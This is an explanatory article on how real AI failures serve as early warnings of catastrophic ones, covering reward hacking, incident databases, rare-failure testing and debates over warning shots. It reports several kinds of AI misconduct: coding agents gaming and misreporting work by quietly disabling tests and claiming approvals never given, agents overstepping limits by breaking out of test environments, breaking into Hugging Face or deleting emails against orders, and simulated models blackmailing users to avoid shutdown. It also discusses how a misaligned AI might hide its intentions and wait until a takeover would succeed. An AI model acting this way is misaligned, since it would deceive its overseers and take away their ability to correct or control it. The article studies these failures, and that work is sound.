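# Real AI failures as early warnings of catastrophic ones

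## What counts as an early warning

In AI safety, an early warning is a real failure of a current AI system that has something in common with a much larger failure people fear from more capable systems. Because the larger failure has not happened, researchers can only study the smaller one. They can examine what the system did, why it did it, and whether the same thing could happen where more is at stake.

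In a much-cited case from 2016, OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It used reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program instead steered the boat in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

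OpenAI called this "harmless and amusing" in a game. The worry was about other settings, where people often can't write down exactly what they want from a system, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. Suppose a far more capable system learns to pursue such a stand-in and can also work out that people will correct it if they notice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to seek resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any objective. If this went far enough, humans could no longer stop the system.

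The boat's behavior matched only the first step in that sequence. It had no concept of developers who might switch it off.

### The vocabulary

**Reward hacking** is getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. It is a form of **misalignment**, which is a system's pursuit of something its developers or users did not intend. The boat's route was not a plain mistake, because it steered very well towards the wrong thing. **Scheming** is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The boat was not scheming, because it did nothing covert.

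**Loss of control** is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, distinguishes this from single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings, and argues that it requires both the capability to take control and the **propensity** to do so. Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. A **rogue deployment**, in which AI agents run inside an organisation without its knowledge or permission, would be a lesser event on the way to loss of control.

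An **AI agent** is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. A **transcript** records what the model was told, what it wrote and what it did in one session. It often includes a **chain of thought**, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Investigators use both in a **root-cause investigation** to trace a failure back to training, instructions or surroundings.

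The terms for the events themselves are less settled. Broadly, an **incident** is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or clearly went against what its users or developers intended. The OECD's definition, quoted in full in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), is narrower. It requires actual harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm separately, as **hazards**. The boat was not an incident by that definition, but the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, lists it as number 65.

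A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The most famous one, retold in Cuthbertson's *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (2025), happened in September 1983, when a new Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five incoming missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to believe the warning. Aviation treats near misses as seriously as crashes. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

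People often use "precursor" and "warning shot" interchangeably. A **precursor** is a smaller failure that shares a cause or a step with a possible larger one. A **warning shot** is a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people to act against a larger danger. Some writers define warning shots much more strictly. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) records a definition under which only a global catastrophe qualifies. A failure can easily be a precursor without being a warning shot, or the reverse, because the first depends on its causes and the second on how people might respond to it.

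### Three uses of a case

People collect failures for different purposes, and a case that serves one may be useless for another. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database for engineers who want to know what can go wrong, researchers who want to know whether a type of failure is becoming more common, and anyone who has to convince a colleague that a precaution is necessary.

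One well-understood case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. The boat case proves that training on a stand-in for a task can produce a system that beats people on the stand-in while abandoning the task. It would prove this even if 999 other training runs had gone fine.

To measure how common a failure is, a researcher needs to know how many cases were examined in total, and most collections don't record that. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, one of the exceptions, covers 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. It reports severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them and of misrepresenting success in about another 2 percent, or roughly 170 sessions for each behaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in detail 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. It can't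 show how common such cases are, because METR picked the most interesting ones from its own tests and otherwise relied mostly on what companies chose to publish. News-based archives have a further bias. Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists and so over-represents incidents that attract attention.

How much an incident persuades people has surprisingly little to do with the evidence it provides. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some AI security experts had long thought that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to create public pressure. AI Impacts says the harm from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was too small to measure, yet no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades. The accident was not the only cause, since the industry was already cancelling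 orders before it happened. AI Impacts also says that mad cow disease helped turn European opinion against genetically modified crops, although the disease had little to do with them.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favours halting frontier AI development, gives eight criteria for an event that would move society to act. Several of them describe the audience's state of mind. One is that people must perceive AI as the cause, though the essay says it is not critical whether AI really was. For someone trying to learn what is true, only the actual cause matters.

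A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's objection that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Observers can disagree about whether an incident is a warning or a minor, easily patched bug, and how the incident is presented can decide which view prevails. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, recalls that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of its test environment and posted on public web pages without being asked, months before similar escapes made headlines. Anthropic had disclosed the incident, but in a 244-page document that few policymakers were going to read.

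### What a useful warning must show

A failure is worth acting on as an early warning only if it happened outside a contrived experiment, its cause is known, that cause could operate at a larger scale, and there is still time to act.

A failure can happen in a laboratory without being contrived. Anthropic has described simulations in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, covertly changed code or helped to commit fraud. The company calls these results early warning signs but says they are not real-world incidents. Researchers had built the scenes to see whether the model would misbehave. METR leaves such tests out of its catalogue, but it does include 18 cases from tests of ability, where the model was supposed to solve a problem and cheated unprompted. That seems like the right place to draw the line, because what matters is whether somebody arranged for the failure. OpenAI's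 boat was not contrived in this sense, since nobody there intended it to go in circles. The distinction is important because the evidence from arranged failures is thin. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies bearing on loss of control and found none whose results clearly carry over to real use. They add that for the most dangerous behaviours such a study may be impossible to run responsibly.

The boat's failure is about as well explained as any, because the scoring rule accounts for everything the boat did. Failures in modern systems are rarely so easy to explain. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the reason was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes, each beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. A failure whose cause is unknown is only an anecdote, because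 it doesn't show whether the next model will repeat it or what to change to prevent that.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the cause could operate at a larger scale, which depends on what happens to the failure as systems get better. Some failures fade as systems become more capable, but reward hacking may get worse. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that, given a slightly wrong objective, a weak learning algorithm may never find the loophole, while a very good one can find an intricate solution quite unlike the intended one.

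A warning must also come while people can still prevent the disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a severe pandemic started with AI's help, which might occupy governments so completely that they lose the chance to govern AI while its development continues. This requirement conflicts with the others because evidence about cause and scale improves as the danger gets closer, while the time left to use it shrinks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma": policies based on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed.

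When a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, the failure is real and there is plenty of time to fix it. But the cause is usually known only in outline, and the error doesn't grow into a loss of control, because the model wasn't pursuing a goal. A factual error can still be catastrophic if it feeds into the wrong system. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. That case is a warning about the systems that act on an error, and the remedy is to keep a person in the loop who can question the output, as Petrov did.

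*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes failures that could meet all four requirements. Some coding agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Others claimed a reviewer's approval that they had never received. This happened during ordinary work that nobody had staged. Almost any large AI catastrophe would also require an AI to get past a check by lying about it. The damage so far is modest, and people can still change the training, permissions and monitoring. The cause isn't yet known, but an investigation might find it.

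A bigger candidate came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got stuck on a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a main cause and gives the circling boat as an example of it.

### The first lists, 2016 to 2020

People began collecting AI failures about a decade ago. One of the founding documents, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), gives a timeline of 16 failures between 1959 and 2016. (The second author, listed as M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is evidently fictitious.) The timeline includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and leaves out hacking. Some entries are trivial, such as the voice assistant that began calling its user "Ambulance" after being told "call me an ambulance". Others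 involve deaths. The 1982 entry, about software that was meant to make discoveries but learned to cheat instead, describes reward hacking 34 years before the boat in the CoastRunners game.

The paper forecast from this list that failures would grow in frequency and severity in proportion to AI's capability, and that those of narrow systems were "just a warning" of what general ones would do. It also saw an exponential trend in the timeline, but the evidence for that trend is weak. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016, and the same pattern would also appear if the compilers remembered recent news better.

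The 2016 forecast has had a mixed record. Incident counts rose, and Cuthbertson gives a record 253 for 2024. But the number of people using AI rose too, and a count of news reports can't be used to tell how much of the increase came from wider use. On severity, Hoffmann concluded in October 2025, drawing on more than 200 reviewed incidents, that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with how capable the model was. Much of the damage came from simple, single-purpose systems used carelessly. Her cases predate the break-ins of 2026, which weaker models could not have carried out, so for that class of failure the forecast looks better now than it did a year ago.

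A second kind of list was narrower and more useful for early warning. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had gathered around 60 examples of what they called specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. The boat is one of them. In another, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead. In a third, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object so that a human judge would think it had grasped the object. Many of the examples exploit bugs in a simulator, but the DeepMind group argued that they still matter because the real problem was a false assumption by the designer. A designer might equally forget, the group argued, that real infrastructure has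 security holes a clever enough agent could find. That was hypothetical in 2020, but six years later OpenAI's agents found such holes in OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

McGregor's paper of the same year took aviation as its model, where an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life and an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. Investigators examine both and file the results in a shared, searchable database. McGregor partly credited this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. His database opened with more than 1,000 reports, many of them about the same events (the Boeing 737 MAX crashes alone had 18), and today's incident databases descend from it or work alongside it. He also noted that the comparison with aviation is imperfect, because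 aeroplanes all do roughly the same thing in roughly the same conditions, whereas people use AI for all kinds of tasks, so each new failure may resemble nothing already on file.

*Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims* looked for deployed systems that had failed in the ways AI risk researchers feared. The specification-gaming lists had the right kind of failure, but almost all of their examples came from demonstrations and toy environments. The incident databases recorded many real events, but most involved other kinds of failure.

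## Why convincing cases are scarce before the danger is acute

Very few of the failures recorded by 2020 were both real and of the kind that AI risk researchers feared, partly because nobody had yet built AI agents that could do much in the real world. But researchers have also given reasons to expect convincing cases to stay scarce until the danger is acute. If they are right, the scarcity is weak evidence of safety, because it would occur whether or not AI was safe.

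### Between harmless and hidden

The AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners could do nothing worse than lose a race. A much more capable system could do a lot of damage, but it would also have a reason to behave well until its developers could no longer correct it. A failure that is both serious and visible therefore has to come from a system whose capabilities fall between these two.

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked for events that would change the minds of more than half the people who dismiss existential risk from AI, such as an AI that tries to take over the world and takes over only North Korea. He suggested that nearly every AI would be either too stupid to scare anyone or too smart to fail, and that one in the narrow band between would probably know it and wait. The most likely route he could think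 of was a system with so little to gain from waiting that it gambles on a 1 percent chance of success, and he put the probability of something like that at about 5 percent.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that this was a very high bar, which even COVID-19 would probably not meet as a warning about pandemics. He expected plenty of cases that would meet an ordinary bar: AI employees embezzling funds, assistants threatening their users, AI soldiers deserting, and systems covering up their failures. He gave maybe a 10 to 20 percent chance that every misaligned AI would want to take over the world. He thought it more likely that people would gradually eliminate the cruder failures, until only those of patient and treacherous systems were left. Kokotajlo conceded that a series of smaller events could persuade people just as well as one big one, and was much more likely.

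Whether failed takeover attempts give us a warning depends largely on how well a system can judge its own chances. Suppose AI gets gradually better at seizing control, at deceiving people, and at knowing whether it could seize control yet. If it learns to deceive people and judge its chances before it can seize control, it can hide its intentions and wait, and its first attempt will succeed even though no ability improved suddenly. Sailors planning a mutiny have a similar reason to wait until they expect to succeed.

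If AI systems' self-knowledge lags behind their abilities, some will act too early and fail, starting with the one that most underestimates how long to wait. For example, 1,000 misaligned systems might each be guessing when to act. If the right time is 24 months away and their independent guesses scatter around it with a standard deviation of five months, the earliest guess will typically be about eight months, so the first attempt will come more than a year too soon. With only three systems, the earliest guess will typically be about 20 months. It is unclear which case is closer to reality, because companies run very many copies of the same model, and a thousand copies that reason alike may amount to a single guess.

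No public case looks like a botched takeover, so this part of the argument is still untested. The serious cases of 2026 came from reward hacking instead. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. Waiting only helps an agent whose goal can be achieved later, and an agent trying to score well on today's test gains nothing by waiting until next year. For reward hacking, at least, the range in which failures are both serious and visible has turned out to be fairly wide.

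### What patching leaves behind

When developers see a failure, they usually train the model until it stops or nearly stops. This is good for users, but it also changes which failures remain. Suppose a model misbehaves openly in 90 of every 10,000 tasks and covertly in 10, and its developers eliminate nine-tenths of the open cases. That leaves 9 open cases and 10 covert ones. Total misbehaviour has fallen by about four-fifths, but the covert share has risen from a tenth to more than half.

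Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares complain that AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the misbehaviour appears only in fringe cases, without finding out what went wrong. They make this argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for halting frontier AI development. They contrast this approach with NASA's response to the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and could trace the fire to its probable source, a silver-plated copper wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. Sycophancy in chatbots, however, was still a problem in August 2025, months after highly publicised cases and many attempts to train it away.

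The complaint about method seems fair, but the prediction that only hidden failures would remain hasn't come true. Ten years after the boat-racing example, agents still visibly hack their rewards because patching has been too weak to stop them.

If open misbehaviour fell sharply in some future model, developers would want to know whether they had removed a cause or had only taught the model what their monitors look for. They could find out more easily if they kept some of their monitoring entirely out of training, because a real fix should also reduce the misbehaviour that this monitoring finds.

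### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Developers can only patch what they have noticed, and small tests miss rare behaviour. If a model does something in one of every 1,000 runs, 100 tests have only about a 10 percent chance of showing it (1 − 0.999^100). In a million uses, it will happen about 1,000 times.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 tests | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | Expected cases in a million uses |
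|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

Testing that finds no failures rules out less than people tend to assume. If a behaviour occurs in 3 percent of runs, a set of 100 tests will miss it about one time in 20.

All of this assumes that every run carries the same risk, which is rarely true. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own "elicitation probability" p, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour. The chance of at least one bad answer among n queries is then

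1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and a handful of risky queries can account for most of it. This makes repetition less useful than one might hope. Suppose the average of 1 in 1,000 arises because one query in every 1,000 always sets the behaviour off. A tester with 100 different queries could run each of them a thousand times and would still miss it nine times out of ten.

Differences between queries also let testers forecast risk across far more queries than they can test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimated p for each test query, including queries that the model refuses nearly every time, and took the ten highest values. When these are rescaled to −log(−log p), they rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, and the researchers extended that line to numbers they hadn't tested. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000,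 and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. That is a wide margin, but an ordinary test of 900 queries might have found nothing. The method requires that the test queries resemble the ones people will really send, and that the tester already knows which behaviour to look for.

Test queries often don't resemble real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) lists three faults in the usual tests: they cover too few situations, they use prompts chosen for being difficult, and models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently. To get closer to real use, the researchers took ChatGPT conversations between people and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply.

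The simulation correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would rise or fall 92 percent of the time when its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts on the same categories. But it underestimated "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

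Even with a test on this scale, the group could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003 percent of replies. That rate amounts to 30,000 cases in every billion replies, and deployed models receive billions of queries a day, according to Jones and colleagues.

Other researchers try to estimate failure rates below such floors by altering a copy of the model so that it fails often, studying those failures, and working backwards to how often the original would produce them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does this by training the copy step by step towards the failure, and needs no examples of the failure to start. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports estimates that track direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000. But the altered copy may fail in different ways from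 the original. In the ALE experiments on more complex programming tasks, some of the standard estimators gave rates that were far too low when the copy's failures didn't include the original's.

Of the reasons convincing cases are scarce, the rarity of the behaviour is probably the easiest to overcome, since wider use alone will make rare behaviour appear. Wider use doesn't help when a single occurrence would be a catastrophe, and even 1,000 cases in a million uses give no warning if nobody reads the transcripts.

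### What happens inside companies

The strongest models run first inside the companies that build them. Outsiders learn about failures there only if the company publishes them or the damage reaches someone else. The OpenAI simulation is unusually open about its methods and errors, but even its main forecasts exclude employee traffic and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of its experiments does cover agents used inside the company.

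The same problem affects cases of misuse. If somebody used an AI model to help create a pathogen, the best evidence may well be in the model provider's records. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives several reasons this evidence might not be found or disclosed. The provider may not have kept the conversation, especially if its safeguards didn't classify it as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to stop the misuse may also have failed to flag it. The provider may prefer to conceal what happened. A careful attacker would split the work across several accounts and models, or use a model that nobody monitors.

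Two cases from 2026 show that public knowledge of an AI failure can depend on whether it affects anyone outside the company. The public account of Claude Mythos Preview's escape came from Anthropic itself. The Hugging Face intrusion had a victim outside OpenAI, which could inspect its own systems and had its own reasons to talk. Smaller incidents inside OpenAI had come before it, but they had no outside victim to report them. A company's worst internal failures could therefore stay hidden from the public, and it is unclear how many there are.

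### How a harmless case stops counting

Some cases are public from the start but still convince few people. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some users. Gwern's *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024) uses the episode to explain why people who say they are waiting for a warning may not recognise one. A weak system's failed attempt at manipulation looks amateurish and even adorable, much as a small child's threat to kill someone is funny. People can laugh at the child because they know that children nearly always grow up into normal adults, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI models.

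Microsoft patched Sydney, and people made songs and memes about it. Similar personas later turned up in other companies' models, most strikingly in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without the usual safety tuning, but by then the story no longer drew much attention. Gwern thinks they probably appeared because those models had trained on web pages full of Sydney's conversations. Accident investigators use the term "normalisation of deviance" for this pattern of losing concern, in which something goes wrong, nothing bad follows, and people conclude that the danger was overblown and carry on until it causes real harm.

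The process also applies to things much more serious than a rude chatbot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls it "frog boiling" and finds it in the use of armed robots. Drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024, causing regional outrage but no lasting response. Ukrainian forces have since carried out assaults using only robots, and the press covers these as defence-industry news. Any one of these steps might have been shocking without the others.

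Still, it is sometimes right to explain a case away. Yudkowsky and Soares list the usual reasons for dismissing an AI's attempt to escape: it happened rarely, the laboratory scenario was contrived, or the model may have been playing a role. They present these as excuses, but each is a factual claim that investigators could check, and some will be true. The problem is accepting them without checking, which is easier when no harm resulted.

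### Whether warnings will come at all

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

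In Yudkowsky's reading, the students weren't held back by doubt about the fire. They were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it makes it socially acceptable for everyone to leave. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would arrive without any such alarm. There might be smoke, but people would always be able to argue about it. He ended by warning, in lines that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) picked out, that those who wait for certainty will on average not act until it is essentially over. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is where he works.)

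"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" is mainly about how near AGI is and about public agreement. It hardly discusses incidents, though people often cite it as a prediction that there will be no warning shots. Yudkowsky did give "a significant chunk" of probability to AGI arriving with few signs outside a secret project. He compared this to atomic weapons, which most of the world learned of from the news about Hiroshima. Even the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one.

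In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that warnings may come but are unlikely to be clear, mainly because harm doesn't grow in proportion to capability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, they write, just as a primate a tenth of the way to being human doesn't get a tenth of the way to the moon. A superintelligence would give no warning because it would not fail. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a much dumber system, and they could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted bioweapon attack, companies might say that the real problem was terrorists and ask for permission to hurry ahead with better defences. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that escape attempts will become so familiar that nobody will report it when AIs try a little harder.

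*Warning shots for AI existential risk* reaches a similar conclusion by testing AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure against criteria such as whether the event would be sudden, surprising and clearly due to AI. A pandemic would be shocking enough, but nobody has settled where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a pathogen's makers depended on AI would be harder still. Cyberattacks are easier to attribute, but people have expected them for years. The essay describes it as "quite plausible" that no warning will ever produce an adequate response. This is a weaker claim than saying no warning will occur, although readers can easily confuse the two.

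The opposing case is that the early arguments were about the wrong kind of AI. They tended to assume a single system with stable long-term goals, which could safely wait. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a 2026 essay, points out that companies keep retraining and replacing their models. A model that expects developers to change its goals before it is strong enough to win may have to act early or not at all, and a desperate attempt is likely to be clumsy.

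The essay's second argument is that AI abilities are uneven. A system can do one part of a plan very well and another badly, or overestimate its abilities in an unfamiliar setting, and so fail visibly. The essay also argues that slow or stalled progress would leave more time for partial failures. It claims only that high-profile warnings are more likely than people used to think, not that they are likely.

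Retraining could also have the opposite effect. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* admits in a note that a model confident of shaping its successors' goals might prefer to do that quietly and never risk an open attempt. The argument from uneven abilities does not have this weakness and seems the most solid of the three.

### The predictions after 2026

Serious cases did become public in 2026, and the people who expected visible failures short of catastrophe look right. A reader who found *Preparing for a Warning Shot* after the Hugging Face intrusion commented that the intrusion seemed to be just what the essay had described. Christiano's 2020 forecast also looks fairly accurate, including the cover-ups it predicted, if one reads "AI employees" as coding agents that disable a test and don't mention it.

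The intrusion fits some of the reasons behind these forecasts better than others. It fits the argument from uneven abilities, since the agents could break into another company's systems yet badly misunderstood what a test was for. It does not support the argument from retraining, at least on OpenAI's account, which describes agents pursuing a better score and contains no sign of a model trying to protect its goals from its developers.

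The pessimists were also partly wrong. Yudkowsky's scenario in which there would be hardly any sign outside a secret project hasn't come true, though it was only one of several he considered. The prediction that further escapes would not be news was wrong in July 2026, when they made headlines, but about right for Mythos Preview a few months earlier. His central claim, that people would always be able to dispute the warning signs, has held up well.

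Outsiders can now read about a fair number of real cases, but there is still no agreement about their causes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* argues that current models do show misalignment, including dishonesty and reward hacking, but not the adversarial, scheming sort that a takeover would need. According to the essay, when a model fails to do what its user meant, the failure is still related to the task, because the model follows its instructions too literally or tries too eagerly to finish. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description.

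But a failure can be both related to the task and covert. A coding agent that falsely claims a reviewer's approval is trying to finish its job, and it is also lying to get past a check. The public record rarely shows whether such behavior is an early form of scheming or merely bad work, because it usually describes what an agent did in much more detail than why.

Successful concealment is also missing from the record, because every known case of an AI hiding something is one that somebody discovered. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted roughly 170 sessions with severe evasion of monitoring. The true number is about 190 if its methods catch nine in ten such sessions, or about 1,700 if they catch one in ten, and researchers can't tell which from the count alone. They can estimate the catch rate by planting cases and seeing how many the monitor finds, but that only covers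 tricks a researcher has thought of. Researchers may find some of the missed cases later if they have kept the transcripts and recheck them with a better monitor.

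## Collecting cases from news reports and public posts

People outside the AI companies can only study failures that somebody else has made public. The oldest collections rely on journalists, and a newer one relies on users who post screenshots of their AI agents misbehaving. Both kinds contain real precursors of catastrophic failures, but their totals are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail, though headline writers tend to use them that way.

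### Databases built on news

The AI Incident Database's editorial guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, where an AI system is implicated. The editors record what published sources allege without judging whether it is true. They accept or reject reports under a set of rules that keeps growing because nobody has settled the line between ordinary algorithms and AI. If the alleged harm has not yet happened or come to light, they file it separately as an "issue".

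Most incidents have several supporting news reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives totals of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. The database has since reached incident 1697 and report 7977, so the average is still between four and five reports per incident.

Editors must also decide what counts as one event. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies a thousand travellers, a thousand entries would overwhelm the editors, so they can file near-identical cases as variants of a single incident. Hoffmann points out that some entries also combine several related harms because the news stories they follow did so. The database therefore covers more harmful events than it has entries.

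The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated collection. Its monitor gathers news articles into entries. An AI system labels each entry as an incident, a hazard or "complementary information", such as news about a proposed regulation, and writes a short justification. The system also labels the industry, the people affected and the type of harm. The OECD describes the monitor as an evidence base for policymakers.

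Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tried to sort the AI Incident Database by how each harm came about. They annotated more than 200 incidents, looking in each for a chain of events that led directly from an AI system's behaviour to the harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from the recurring patterns. Because these incidents were not a random sample, CSET then checked the scheme against another 200 chosen at random.

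Three of the six mechanisms involve someone who means to do harm. "Harm by design" covers systems built for a harmful purpose, such as apps that make fake nude images of real people. "Misuse" covers ordinary systems used for harmful purposes, as when users of the forum 4chan made a commercial voice generator imitate celebrities saying hateful things. "Attacks on AI systems" covers harm caused by tampering with a system. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system causes harm simply because of where someone deployed it.

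This scheme considers only people's intentions. If a coding agent noticed that it couldn't delete certain files and found another way to delete them, that would be an "AI failure", the category for errors, malfunctions and bias. The same category would include a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter because it didn't detect the glass. This suits Hoffmann's purpose of working out whose conduct a safeguard should change. But someone looking for early warnings needs to know whether the system was pursuing something its user didn't want and whether it hid this, and news reports seldom show either.

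### Why the totals mislead

In August 2026 several outlets reported that a British project, the Loss of Control Observatory, had logged more than 300 cases in July of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. The OECD's monitor recorded this story as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, and labelled it an incident, so anyone who counts OECD entries will count these cases as one. The entry's labels are also questionable, because the automated justification cites injury to people through cyberattacks and disruption of digital infrastructure, but the assigned harm types are "public interest" and "psychological".

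Charts that combine several databases inherit all of these differences. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* draws on the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and other sources, and shows 147 incidents since 2015. The AI Incident Database alone added 148 between May and July 2026. The counts differ because Globaia shows a curated selection. Globaia concludes from its chart that documented harm follows deployment rather than capability, but this conclusion depends heavily on which 147 incidents its curators picked.

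A single database with a consistent unit can mislead too. Of the 148 new entries in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), at least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election had led Atherton to look at local coverage, and then at earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. Only 11 entries fall under "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse", the category closest to the failures that AI safety researchers worry about. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what he had time to research.

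Most of those 11 entries involve people using AI for crime or tricking an AI system. One is a clear case of an agent defying its user. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents, began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite repeated commands to stop. The database assigned this event an incident number more than two months later, a delay that would be a serious problem in an emergency, though not for historical research.

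Changes in the mix of incidents can also create false trends. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a project that classifies AI risks, publishes a tracker in which a language model labels everything in the AI Incident Database. The proportion of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that systems became more reliable, because systems that generate images, voices and video now account for around half of reported incidents, and fraud has taken a growing share. If reliability failures held steady at 100 a year while deepfake cases rose from 50 to 300, the share due to unreliability would fall from two-thirds to a quarter.

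### Searching posts on X

Journalists have little reason to report that a coding agent lied about running a test. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, looked for such cases on the social network X, where many software developers post screenshots of their work. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes their search of posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers wanted evidence from ordinary use, partly because critics had called laboratory experiments on scheming contrived.

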